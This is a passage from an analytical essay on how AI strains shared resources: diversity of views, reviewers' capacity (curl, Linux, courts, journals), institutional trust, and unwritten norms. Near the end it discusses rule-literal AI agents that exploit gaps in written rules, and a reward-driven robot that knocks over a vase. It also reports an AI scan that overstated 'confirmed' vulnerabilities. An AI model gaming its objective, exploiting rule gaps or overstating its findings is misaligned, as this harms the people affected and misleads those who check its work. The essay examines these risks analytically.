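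*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models an AI system that learns from people's beliefs and then influences them. Everyone starts with one independent clue about an unknown quantity and repeatedly adjusts towards the views of the people they listen to. The ideal result is the simple average of all the clues, but the group usually misses this average because some people have too much influence.

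The AI system publishes a weighted average of everyone's beliefs, and people move part of the way towards it. The next average then includes beliefs that the previous one shaped, so it counts some clues repeatedly. A range of weights can reliably improve on having no AI across the social networks the team considered, but only if the system updates more slowly than a threshold speed. Exceeding that speed doesn't start a self-reinforcing decline.

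The team then compared one global system with several local ones. Suppose one town knows about farming and another about fishing. A farming system that learns from the first town and a fishing system that learns from the second are both better than no AI. A single global system has to give each town the same weight on both topics. Giving the farmers more weight improves its answers about farming but worsens those about fishing. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues prove that replacing the local systems with the global one makes learning worse on at least one topic, though the global system might still be better than no AI.

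The proof depends on the global system using the same weights for every topic. A single large AI model might avoid the problem if it learned to rely on farmers for farming and on fishermen for fishing. The proof also assumes that people get no new evidence after their first clue, so nobody can discover from a failed harvest that the shared advice was wrong. The strongest practical lesson is that an AI system shouldn't learn from beliefs it has just influenced as if they were independent evidence.

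### Restoring variety

AI could also add to diversity by introducing people to a method or a foreign literature they would never have found. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, for example, describes the agents it tested as methodologically diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety of models' answers. Using models from different families can also help. If nine equally accurate models are as informative as two independent judges, averaging their answers makes the typical error about 30 per cent smaller than one model's.

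Individual users may have little reason to seek variety. A person who sees only their own answer can't tell that thousands of others received nearly the same one, and most of the benefit of a different answer goes to other people. Jiang and colleagues argue that if models were trained to give more varied answers by default, users wouldn't have to choose special settings. A company could also give each employee a different starting prompt, or have some teams form their own view before they consult a model.

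### Measuring what remains

Embeddings make it easy to track variety in millions of texts, but the score can change for reasons unrelated to ideas, as it did with the stock phrases in medical papers. The average distance between papers can also barely change when a rare approach disappears. If one paper in 100 takes that approach, only about two pairs in 100 include such a paper. Researchers would need to count separately how many people still use each approach.

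Error correlation is closer to what matters for pooled judgement, but it can only be calculated for questions with known answers, such as diagnoses and forecasts, and not for novels or research plans. A higher effective number of judges also doesn't always make a crowd more accurate. Suppose 1,000 people count as two independent judges because their errors have a correlation of 0.5. If everyone added enough random noise to their estimates to reduce the correlation to 0.1, they would count as ten. Their average would be no more accurate, because the shared error would remain.

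A hospital could avoid that mistake by having its doctors record one diagnosis before they see the AI's suggestion and another afterwards. It could then compare the two sets of diagnoses on how often individual doctors were right, how often the majority was right, and how closely the doctors' errors were correlated. The test should include unusual cases, since doctors who rely on the same model might agree harmlessly on familiar diseases but all miss a new one.

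## Attention and the capacity to review what others submit

Someone can catch a mistake that everyone else shares, but only if they have time to look for it. AI could make this harder by making people worse at concentrating, or by giving reviewers far more to check. The evidence for the second effect is much stronger.

Personal attention, the ability to concentrate on one thing, runs low over a long day and recovers with rest. Nobody can save a quiet afternoon's attention for a busy week, so it may not be a reserve. It would count as one only if years of distraction lowered the level it returns to after rest.

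There is only weak evidence that systems that optimize engagement, such as video feeds that pick each clip to keep people watching, do the lasting damage to attention they are often blamed for. Surveys that link heavy use to poor concentration can't show which came first, because people who already struggle to concentrate may find a feed harder to put down. They also often rely on people's own reports of both. Better concentration after a few days without a phone would not establish lasting damage either, because the phone may simply have been interrupting people, just as the Polish endoscopists may have changed their habits without losing any skill. A better test would assign people at random to months with or without such a feed, then measure their concentration when they were rested and away from their phones.

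One person can check only so much in a day, and this is better established than the claim that feeds harm attention. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on supervising AI output, cites well-known limits on attention, working memory and vigilance. Those limits would apply even if feeds did no harm.

Review capacity is the amount of work that accountable people can properly examine in a given time. It depends on a stock of judges, patent examiners, editors and programmers who have the skill and authority to check others' work and are still willing to do it. Institutions can't replace them quickly.

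### When checking costs more than writing

The effort of writing submissions used to limit how many arrived. Someone who wanted to challenge a benefits decision had to learn the rules, write a legal argument and deal with the bureaucracy, and many gave up. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) argue that many services have relied on this friction to keep demand manageable. Even modest help can raise demand. When Boston introduced an app for requesting city services, reports rose by 33 per cent.

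AI removes much more of the effort of submitting something than an app does, but checking it still takes a lot of work. DSHR's Blog's *Flooded Zones Part 1* (2026) recounts how the computer scientist Raphael Wimmer used an OpenAI tool to write up an experiment he had never performed in 54 seconds. A volunteer might need two to eight hours to deal with one software bug report, according to an official of the Open Source Security Foundation in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*.

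Suppose a team of five reviewers works together on one submission at a time. They have six hours a day and need 36 minutes for a proper check, so they can handle 10 submissions a day. These numbers are illustrative and not calibrated to a real institution. A simple formula from queueing theory gives the average time between a submission's arrival and the decision:

mean time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

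| Arrivals a day | Mean time to a decision | Mean number waiting or under review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| More than 10 | Grows without end | Grows without end |

Submissions have to wait even when the team has spare capacity overall, because they sometimes arrive in bunches and the team can't save up free time from quiet days. The formula assumes that arrivals are random and that checking times vary a lot. A team with steadier work would have shorter waits but the same limit of 10 a day.

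Crossing this threshold is reversible, as in the earlier example of an office checking applications, but catching up can take longer than falling behind. If a team can review about ten submissions a day and 12 arrive each day for 100 days, the backlog reaches about 200. If arrivals then drop to nine a day, the team needs about 200 days to clear it.

The team may never catch up if reviewers leave. Suppose one of the five resigns during the overload and capacity drops to eight a day. The backlog then keeps growing even after the surge ends and arrivals fall back to nine a day, which gives the remaining four more reason to resign.

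The team could also keep up with 12 submissions a day by spending 24 minutes on each instead of 36, which would raise its capacity to 15. Decisions would take a third of a day on average, and anyone who looked only at the queue would think the team was coping. Naito describes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of submissions, L is the time each one needs, and C is the reviewers' total time. Submissions that take longer to review can also exceed this limit. If AI-written documents took 45 minutes each to check, the team could handle only eight a day and would fall behind at nine.

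Naito calls the constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices that hurried reviews are worse. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

### Courts and government offices

Schmitz and colleagues examined whether AI is already causing such surges by screening 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries, and found 84 cases. Each case needed a plausible way for AI to make submitting easier, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source that attributed the change to AI. In 87 per cent of cases, people had used a language model to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Submissions became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50.

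Germany's social courts hear disputes over matters such as welfare and pensions. Some of these courts had 55 per cent more cases in 2025 than the year before and largely blamed AI-generated claims. Some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The link to AI rests on the courts' own judgement, and a change in benefit rules or a weak economy could also send more people to court. Schmitz and colleagues found no evidence that claimants had become more likely to win.

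Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources blamed it in the other 26. Schmitz and colleagues argue that if AI weren't involved, all these sources would have had to make the same mistake independently. But officials who read the same news about AI may not have reached their conclusions independently. Only 25 cases include figures over time, and some of the surges began before ChatGPT's release. Schmitz and colleagues make no causal claims. Their study probably also missed surges that nobody had linked to AI, especially on services that use short forms, where an AI-written submission looks like any other.

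Some of the extra demand is beneficial, because people who use AI to finally claim benefits they were always entitled to are better off, even if the office has more work. Most cases involved ordinary people acting in good faith, although a few involved organized campaigns or faked medical certificates. Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far and expect the greatest risk where a successful claim is worth money and a complicated procedure used to deter people, as in courts and tax offices. Long waits there could also reduce public trust in governments.

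### Bug reports: from junk to too many good ones

The link to AI is clearer in software, where people who receive bug reports can often recognize AI writing. The problem has also changed most there. curl, a free program for transferring data, runs in phones, cars and most other connected devices. The project used to pay rewards, called bug bounties, for reports of security flaws. Axios quotes an estimate by curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, that fewer than 5 per cent of the reports in 2025 were genuine. The share was once above 15 per cent, according to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*.

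Stenberg first tried to discourage careless AI use. LWN reports that he asked people to declare whether they had used AI, and they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. He ended the bounty in January 2026.

Then the reports got better. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all showed signs of AI, and 15 to 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities. Because the confirmed share had also at least tripled, there were at least six times as many vulnerabilities to fix. Ending the bounty might have deterred careless reporters, but according to etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg mainly credited better AI tools because many other projects had seen the same improvement.

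Good reports can take more work than bad ones. The maintainers, who look after the code, can drop a false report once they have refuted it. If the flaw is real, they also have to fix it, work out which versions it affects and publish a detailed warning. Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* (2026) that by May the project was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and that he was spending nearly all his days on them.

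In July curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports so that its maintainers could rest, though customers with paid support contracts still got full service (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). In the first week after reopening, curl received only seven reports, far fewer than the maintainers had feared, and one was a confirmed vulnerability (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 8 August 2026).

The relief was temporary. Stenberg (2026) reports in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the project's October release was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities. *Scrutinize our assessments* describes how, from 26 October, the project required people to report less serious flaws in public, where anyone could help assess them. Stenberg said that all the key maintainers felt strained and overloaded.

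One of the October fixes closed a hole that, in rare conditions, could have let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. A researcher at Anthropic found it with the company's new scanning tool, which presumably uses AI. A rule against AI-assisted reports might have kept that report out. But people still have to check what AI finds. In May, a scan of curl with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours checking the list and accepted one.

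Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, has a similar problem. Two years ago, the security list for its kernel, the core of the system, received two or three reports a week. By March 2026 it received five to ten a day, according to an estimate by the maintainer Willy Tarreau in Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*. That is at least an elevenfold increase. Most of the reports were sound, but many were duplicates because researchers were running the same tools on the same code. Each duplicate takes time to check and leads to no new fix.

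The Linux project now asks people to report AI-found bugs in public. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, reasoned that such bugs aren't secret, since others with the same tool can find them. A public list lets people see what others have already reported, so it can save reviewers' time without turning anyone away.

No software project has yet shown the spiral of resignations in the example. curl's security team had seven members at one earlier point and six in October 2026, but volunteer teams vary in size, and nothing links the difference to overload. There is some sign, however, that good submitters are leaving. According to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*, Shubham Shah, an experienced security researcher, complained that companies now take much longer to act on genuine reports and said he couldn't see himself continuing to send his best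 work to some of them. If people like him stop submitting before others do, reviewers will have to read more junk for each real flaw they find.

### Academic papers and their reviewers

AI has affected peer review as well as the writing of papers. According to DSHR's Blog, Pangram, a company that sells a tool for detecting AI-written text, classed 21 per cent of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), or 15,899 reviews, as fully AI-generated. ICLR is a leading AI conference. The figure depends on the tool's accuracy, and it doesn't show whether reviewers read the papers carefully before asking AI to write up their notes. But reviewers who had AI do the whole job added to the count of completed reviews without examining anything. Papers could therefore have received much less scrutiny than that count suggested, even if each had a full set of reviews.

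DSHR's Blog also describes a study by Gartenberg and colleagues of *Organization Science*, a management journal. Submissions rose by 42 per cent after ChatGPT's release. The number with little or no AI text fell, so papers with more AI text accounted for the whole increase. This is better evidence than a rise in the total alone, though it too relies on Pangram. Some authors may also have used AI only to polish papers they would have submitted anyway. Papers with more AI text were harder to read, so each may take longer to review.

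arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, has tightened its rules several times. In 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that hadn't already passed peer review. arXiv attributes the surge in submissions partly to generative AI, according to The Decoder. Since January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reports. arXiv also limits each person to two new submissions a month, and authors who post unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026).

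### Whom the remedies exclude

Most ways to protect reviewers keep out some people with good submissions.

| Remedy | Example | Who loses out | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fees | Australia has considered bringing back fees for requests to see government documents | People with little money | Many countries forbid them for welfare claims |
| Limits per person | arXiv's two submissions a month | Honest people with more to submit | Submissions can still get longer, and people can open extra accounts |
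| Identity checks or endorsements | arXiv's rule for first-time authors | Newcomers without contacts, people without digital identification, and anyone who needs to stay anonymous | Real people can still submit junk |
| Proof that the problem is real | GitHub, which hosts software projects, requires a working demonstration of a security flaw | People who notice a real flaw but can't demonstrate it | AI may learn to produce the proof too |
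| AI triage | HackerOne, a platform for bug reports, offers tools that sort them | People whose good submissions look unusual | Somebody has to check the AI's decisions |
| A temporary pause | curl in July 2026 | Everyone without a paid support contract | Attackers don't pause |

Fees and rate limits are quick to introduce, and Schmitz and colleagues think they will stop most floods of requests to government services. But these measures are hardest on people who are poor or unused to computers, who may have gained the most from AI's help. A fee could shorten a court's queue by turning away people with strong cases. Rate limits combined with identity checks seem fairer, because they restrict people who file hundreds of requests without restricting those who file one.

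AI triage still lets anyone submit. Governments introduced AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases. Triage works best when most submissions are junk, so it would have helped curl more in 2025 than in 2026, when the project had more real vulnerabilities than it could fix. Naito adds that if a person accountable for a decision relies on an unchecked AI, that person is signing off on something nobody has examined.

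Naito instead proposes charging for review effort without judging content. A patent office, for example, could estimate how long an application would take to examine by counting its pages, claims and references. It would cap the total examination time it accepted at once, and applicants over the cap might have to wait longer. An honest inventor with a complicated machine would pay more than someone with a short, worthless application, so this method isn't neutral either. In Naito's simulations, it delays overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone, but the inputs were assumed rather than measured.

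Hiring more reviewers excludes nobody, and Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for more developers. Naito objects that hiring helps only briefly when the load keeps growing. At 30 per cent growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers would delay overload by only 2.6 years. But submissions cannot grow at that rate forever. A program has a limited number of bugs at any one time, and Stenberg mentions a suggestion that reports could level off within a few years, although better tools keep finding more bugs and new code adds new ones. If the surge is temporary, extra reviewers could be enough to get a project through it.

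Governments can also redesign their services. A structured form with a few short fields takes less time to check than a free-form letter and gives AI less room to write at length. Redesigns can take years, so Schmitz and colleagues want governments to start before a surge arrives, beginning with the services most at risk.

### Measuring what is left

Review capacity is easier to measure than most of the reserves considered so far, because institutions can count submissions and track how long people spend on them. But queue length alone gives little warning. In the example, as arrivals increase from five to eight a day, the team uses up most of its spare capacity, yet the average number of submissions in the office rises only from one to four. The share of reviewers' time in use, which rises from 50 to 80 per cent, would show the change much earlier.

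A queue can also be short because reviewers are checking less carefully or because managers have made it harder to submit. An institution therefore needs to record how many minutes reviewers spend on each item and how many people start a submission and give up, as well as the length of the queue.

Minutes per item are ambiguous too. They fall when a good tool saves time and when tired reviewers skim, and they rise when submissions get longer. To tell these causes apart, a patent office could pick a few applications at random each month and have a second examiner check them with no time limit. If the second examiner kept finding problems the first had missed, the office would know it was keeping up only by lowering its standards.

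None of these figures shows whether reviewers are about to leave. A journal could track how many people it asks before one agrees to review a paper, and a volunteer project could ask its maintainers every few months whether they expect to still be involved in a year.

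## Trust in institutions

Agencies that fall behind on their work may also lose the public's trust. Institutional trust is people's willingness to act on what an institution tells them, such as a court ruling or a flood warning, without checking it first. Trustworthiness is how far the institution deserves that trust. If a tax office starts sending wrong bills and people stop believing its letters, their distrust is justified because the office has become less competent. Persuading people to trust it again would only hide the problem. Trust counts as a depleted reserve only when it falls below what the institution deserves.

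Trust can also be too high. A benefits office could use AI to write courteous, convincing explanations of wrong decisions, and people might trust the office more even as its decisions got worse.

### What trust saves

Suppose a benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a year and gets 500 of them wrong. People challenge 300 of the wrong decisions and 100 of the right ones, so the office holds 400 hearings. Then a scandal at another agency makes people suspicious of every government letter. The office is as accurate as before, but people now challenge 350 wrong decisions and 900 right ones. The office has to hold 850 more hearings a year to correct at most 50 more mistakes. These numbers are made up for illustration.

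Trust in institutions reduces the need for enforcement and saves time. A court needs fewer bailiffs if most people who lose a case pay voluntarily, and a warning to boil tap water protects more people if they act on it without waiting for a second opinion.

Trust can also reinforce itself. People who trust a health agency are more likely to follow its advice, which makes its campaigns work better and increases trust further. Losses can compound in the same way. Suppose, again as an illustration, that an agency loses 10 points of trust on a 100-point scale, and the resulting drop in compliance harms its work enough that it loses another 4 points. If each further loss is also two-fifths of the one before, trust falls by about 17 points in total and then levels off. As in the radiology example, this feedback makes the loss larger but doesn't create a tipping point.

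### Hartzog and Silbey against Perlman

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2026) make the broadest argument that AI will deplete trust in institutions. They define an institution as the shared norms and expectations of a field such as law or journalism, which organizations such as courts and newspapers put into practice. An institution lasts only if people inside and outside it believe in its purpose and competence. They argue that AI undermines this belief in three ways.

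First, AI erodes expertise, because staff lose practice and no longer pass on know-how to their successors. Hartzog and Silbey think this harms the institution whether the AI is right or wrong. If it is right, staff become less skilled and less valued. If it is wrong, they must spend time fixing its mistakes, or the mistakes reach the public.

AI also hides moral choices inside a system and removes people who might have objected to them. If an insurer uses AI to choose which medical bills to pay, a patient may learn only that her costs have gone up, not whether there was a good reason. One example of a useful objector is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who disobeyed orders by not telling his superiors about an early-warning system's report of American missiles, which turned out to be false.

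Finally, they argue that AI isolates people, who get less practice at handling disagreement when they turn to a machine instead of a colleague. They cite a survey about "workslop", AI output that creates more work for whoever receives it, in which 42 per cent of recipients said they now saw the sender as less trustworthy. This is weak support for their case, because a colleague who passes on unchecked work really is less trustworthy.

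Hartzog and Silbey call AI "a death sentence" for civic institutions, even when people use it as intended. They admit that these institutions were already fragile and often ineffective.

Andrew Perlman, dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied to Hartzog and Silbey by asking "relative to what?" According to his abstract, reproduced in Indisputably's *Will AI Destroy Institutions?*, they compare institutions that use AI with institutions as they ought to work. His best example, described in the legal scholar Paul Horwitz's Jotwell review, is that for someone who can't afford a lawyer, the alternative to flawed AI help is often no help at all. Surveys suggest that nearly 30 per cent of Americans' legal needs go unmet. A court that hears only from the side with a lawyer already falls short of the rule of law, so a tool that helped the other side make its case could make the court more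 trustworthy. Perlman, who disclosed that the AI model Claude had helped draft his reply, wants people to judge each use of AI separately.

His question is good, but a low starting point doesn't show that AI is harmless, since a bad court can get worse. Much of the dispute depends on facts that nobody has settled.

It is unclear whether AI helps people who would otherwise have had no legal help. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* discusses a working paper that tentatively suggests that it does, but its author has argued that there is little evidence that legal technology helps people. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI won't automatically make legal outcomes cheaper, because the legal profession is regulated, humans need to oversee the work, and the other side can respond. Researchers studying the surge of claims at German social courts found no evidence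 that claimants had become more likely to win.

Hartzog and Silbey also disagree with Perlman about whether institutions can use AI and still keep somebody accountable. Hartzog and Silbey quote a proposal by Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson to keep clear lines of human responsibility and make sure staff can verify that a system is working. Hartzog and Silbey expect people under pressure to save time or money to weaken such safeguards, whereas Perlman thinks the outcome depends on how people use AI. Researchers could test this by putting known errors into an agency's AI recommendations every year and counting how many the staff overrule.

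The third question is how much of the damage AI causes. Horwitz points out that respect for institutional roles was already weakening. In 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, reporters at the *New York Times* protested against the editor of its opinion pages, a separate department, and the publisher later fired the editor. Horwitz compares AI to an accelerant poured on a house already burning. He also suggests that Perlman weighs harms against benefits, while Hartzog and Silbey want precaution because they think the loss could be irreversible.

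### Decisions nobody can answer for

Hartzog and Silbey cite a Dutch case in which an automated system falsely accused 30,000 parents on welfare of fraud and left them without recourse. Parents who trusted the authorities less afterwards were right to. But the reserve of trust would be shrinking if they also stopped believing a health agency that had nothing to do with the scandal.

*Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested how much explanations affect trust. Participants read about an algorithm that had helped to refuse a visa or to flag someone for possible welfare fraud. Explaining the decision raised perceived trustworthiness more than making the algorithm open to inspection did, and part of the benefit extended to the human official. But the effects weren't consistent across the two scenarios, and the decisions were imagined and had no consequences for the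 participants.

A convincing explanation could also make people accept a wrong decision. A stricter experiment would include some wrong decisions and test whether explanations helped people challenge those while accepting the correct ones.

### When a polished application stops meaning much

Institutions also have to decide which outsiders to trust. Employers, universities and grant agencies have long treated a carefully written application as a sign of a capable applicant, because it takes effort to write. Economists call this a costly signal. The signal works when the effort is worthwhile for capable applicants but not for others, and AI removes most of that effort.

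Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how language models changed the value of a well-tailored proposal on Freelancer.com, where people bid for one-off jobs such as designing a website. They had a language model score proposals for coding jobs, mainly on how well each one addressed the particular job. Before language models became common, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by about $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. After March 2024, the same improvement was worth a cut of only about $15.

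Employers had good reason to care less about the proposals. Before AI writing tools, workers who spent longer on a proposal tended to score higher, and those who made more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, the higher-scoring ones tended to have taken less effort. Scores also stopped predicting whether the worker would complete the job.

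Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which proposals carried no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The simulation is more extreme than what happened, since good proposals still had some value in 2024. Even so, the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1 per cent. Workers' benefit fell by about 4 per cent, while employers gained slightly because they paid lower wages.

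Employers also began to rely more on workers' past records. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined about 5 million cover letters from the same platform, sent in the months around the launch of its AI writing tool in April 2023. After the launch, the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52 per cent. It fell even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell which letters those were. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores from past jobs rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or job completion, though they caution that the long-term effect could differ. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the tool launched, so the tool may not explain the whole change.

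Employers were right to trust cover letters less, but they had still lost an easy way to recognize good workers. Judging applicants by their past record instead favours people who already have one. A newcomer who could once have stood out with a good letter may now find it harder to get a first job, which could add to the shortage of openings for beginners. Universities and courts may adapt less easily than these employers, because many of the people who write to them have no record to check.

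### Real evidence dismissed as fake

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron use the term "liar's dividend" for what people gain by claiming that genuine evidence against them is fake. Such claims become more believable as the public hears more about deepfakes, realistic images, recordings or videos made with AI. Poynter's *The real threat of AI is the collapse of trust* reports that politicians and even police have learned to dismiss real footage this way.

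*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a report of a real political scandal, and some then read an invented response from the politician. When the report was written, falsely calling it fake won the politician more support than apologizing or saying nothing. The claim mostly failed when the report was a video. Even for written reports, much of the gain in support may come from denying the scandal rather than from calling the report fake, because Schiff and colleagues say only that the claim worked at least as well as a simple denial. Fact-checking can eliminate the gain, according to *Cry Fake News and Gain Support*.

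They first submitted this work in April 2022, when convincing AI video was much rarer. In *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) repeated the test in early 2024 with genuine videos of two American state politicians slurring their words. Participants who read a claim that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at about 4.2 out of 7, compared with about 3.0 among those who read an apology.

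This conflicts with the earlier result less than it seems to. Schiff and colleagues compared the claim about video with saying nothing, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it only with an apology, which may have lowered the ratings by confirming the scandal. Greater suspicion that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap between the groups. The sample was also small, with 182 people, mostly students, recruited in German.

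Neither team found that a false claim generally reduced trust in the media. In the German experiment, people who thought the video was fake trusted the media slightly less, but they may have already distrusted it. Repeated exposure to such claims could do more harm than one claim in an experiment. *Seeing Is Not Believing* (Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues, 2026) reports that realistic AI videos disrupt people's confidence in authentic ones, which could make a later denial more believable.

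Evidence from Sudan suggests that people judge a recording more by its source than by signs of fakery. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on an AI-generated recording that circulated on social media there. Of these comments, 37 per cent expressed distrust of the source, while only 10.3 per cent mentioned AI. People mostly rejected the recording because it didn't fit their political views. The recording was fake, but the same habit would lead them to reject a genuine one that conflicted with their views. Teaching people to spot deepfakes may therefore help less than having a source that both sides believe.

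### What trust surveys show

The best-known long-running survey series on trust tracks the share of Americans who say they can trust the government in Washington to do what is right "just about always" or "most of the time". Longterm Wiki's *AI-Driven Trust Decline* cites a fall in this share from 73 per cent in 1958 to 17 per cent in 2025. Generative AI can't explain that fall, because the Pew Research Center, which now runs the series, had already recorded 17 per cent in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT's release. Much of the decline happened in the 1960s and 1970s, around the time of the Vietnam War and Watergate.

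In 2023, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed nearly 60,000 people in 30 of its members. Asked to rate their trust in the national government from 0 to 10, 39 per cent gave scores the OECD classed as high or moderately high trust, and 44 per cent gave scores it classed as low or no trust. Trust was more common among people who felt they had a say in what the government does (69 per cent) than among those who felt they had none (22 per cent). This gap fits Hartzog and Silbey's view that people lose faith in decisions they can't influence. But people who already trust the government may also be more likely to believe that it listens to them.

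These questions can't show whether the lower trust is deserved. They also don't separate reliance on an institution from approval of whoever runs it. In the United States, supporters of each party report more trust when their own party holds the presidency, even though most of the officials who process their tax returns stay the same.

### What people do

Behavioural experiments can provide a check on surveys of trust, as long as they measure trust itself. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at places such as banks, hotels and police stations in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner about 40 per cent of the time when the wallet held no money and 51 per cent of the time when it did. The experiment measured the staff's honesty, which is a form of trustworthiness. To measure trust, the researchers would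 have had to ask people how many wallets they expected to be returned.

The same researchers later compared the results with surveys and found that staff returned more wallets in countries where more people said that others could be trusted. Answers about trust therefore reflect real differences in conduct between countries, but this doesn't show that the surveys can detect a small change within one country from year to year.

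Compliance is closer to institutional trust. *Trust and compliance to public health policies in times of COVID-19* (Bargain and Aminjonov, 2020) used phone location data to compare European regions. When governments told people to stay at home, those in regions with higher trust before the pandemic cut non-essential trips more. This supports one step in the loop, from trust to compliance, although the regions could have differed in ways the study didn't measure. Compliance is a poor measure of trust where enforcement is strong. For example, most employees pay income tax whatever they think of the government, because their employer deducts it from their wages.

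The benefits office in the earlier example could measure its reserve of trust more directly. Each year it could have independent examiners check a random sample of its decisions, then compare how often people had challenged the right ones and the wrong ones. If challenges to right decisions rose from 100 to 900 while errors stayed at 500, people would be trusting the office less than it deserved. If errors rose to 1,500 and most of the extra challenges concerned wrong decisions, the office would need to reduce its errors before trying to improve its reputation.

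### Whether trust has a tipping point

None of this evidence shows that AI has pushed trust past a tipping point. The American series is modest evidence that lost trust can return. The share of Americans who trusted the government rose from about a fifth in 1994 to more than half after the attacks of September 2001, then fell again. However, that rise may have reflected a burst of national unity rather than a lasting willingness to rely on officials.

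To show that trust in an institution has a tipping point, researchers would need to measure three effects in that institution: how much a loss of trust reduces compliance, how much lower compliance harms performance, and how much worse performance reduces trust again. Together, these effects would have to turn one loss of trust into another at least as large.

Testing for a tipping point would also require an experiment like the one suggested earlier for hospital departments. A government could introduce an AI system that gives no reasons in a randomly chosen half of its benefits offices, then withdraw it after two years. It would be a sign of a tipping point if people still challenged correct decisions more often in those offices than elsewhere long after accuracy, waiting times and explanations had returned to normal, and the gap was not narrowing.

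## Unwritten norms and AI agents that follow only the written rules

An office that loses people's trust can still fall back on its written rules, but no set of written rules covers everything. Suppose a farmer agrees to deliver 100 pounds of peas to a shop next Tuesday for $200. Both sides understand that the farmer needn't deliver if a hurricane wipes out the crop, and that the shop needn't pay for rotten peas, even though neither exception is written down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, use this example to explain why contracts nearly always have gaps. People can't foresee every situation, and writing down even the ones they can foresee takes time. They leave out some conditions because a court couldn't check them, and others because they expect a judge to know more later than they know now.

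Unwritten norms fill many of the gaps in written rules. Workers show how much depends on unwritten cooperation when they "work to rule", a protest in which they obey every regulation strictly and do nothing more. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott described how Paris taxi drivers with a grievance would all follow the traffic code exactly, which brought traffic to a halt. Traffic normally kept moving because drivers used their judgement about when to bend the code.

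The taxi drivers withheld help that no rule required, but people can also exploit gaps in the written rules by doing things that no rule forbids. A rule-literal agent is an AI agent that takes any action the written rules allow, even if unwritten norms forbid it. The restraint that usually prevents such actions is a societal reserve, and few people notice it because most never try them.

### What holds people back

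Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a worker who gets paid for each box she carries across a room. Nobody has mentioned vases, and one day a vase is in the way. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase and may knock it over. The worker will walk around it, because if she broke it she would feel ashamed and might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or get a bad name. People also avoid many permitted actions because they are too tedious to be worth the effort.

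| What restrains a person | Effect on an AI agent | Effect on the agent's owner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effort | Very little, because an agent can repeat a dull task thousands of times | Only the cost of running the agent |
| Shame | None that anyone has established, though an agent can write an apology | Depends on whether the owner knows what the agent did |
| Reputation | Little, if the agent can open a new account | Strong, if people can trace the agent to its owner |
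| Repeated dealings | Depends on whether its instructions and memory give it a reason to care about future dealings | Strong, if the owner will need the same people again |

A bank that runs an agent under its own name therefore has almost as much to lose from a rude agent as from a rude employee, while an anonymous hobbyist risks much less. Members of a licensed profession may also have a lot to lose. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* tentatively suggests that actuaries would quickly identify and discipline anyone whose agent completed professional exams for them.

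### How people use up a norm

Suppose a town's restaurants have 100 tables and let anyone cancel for free until an hour before dinner. Every Friday, 80 parties book one table each. Any of them could book five and choose later, but that is a nuisance and most people consider it rude. The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative.

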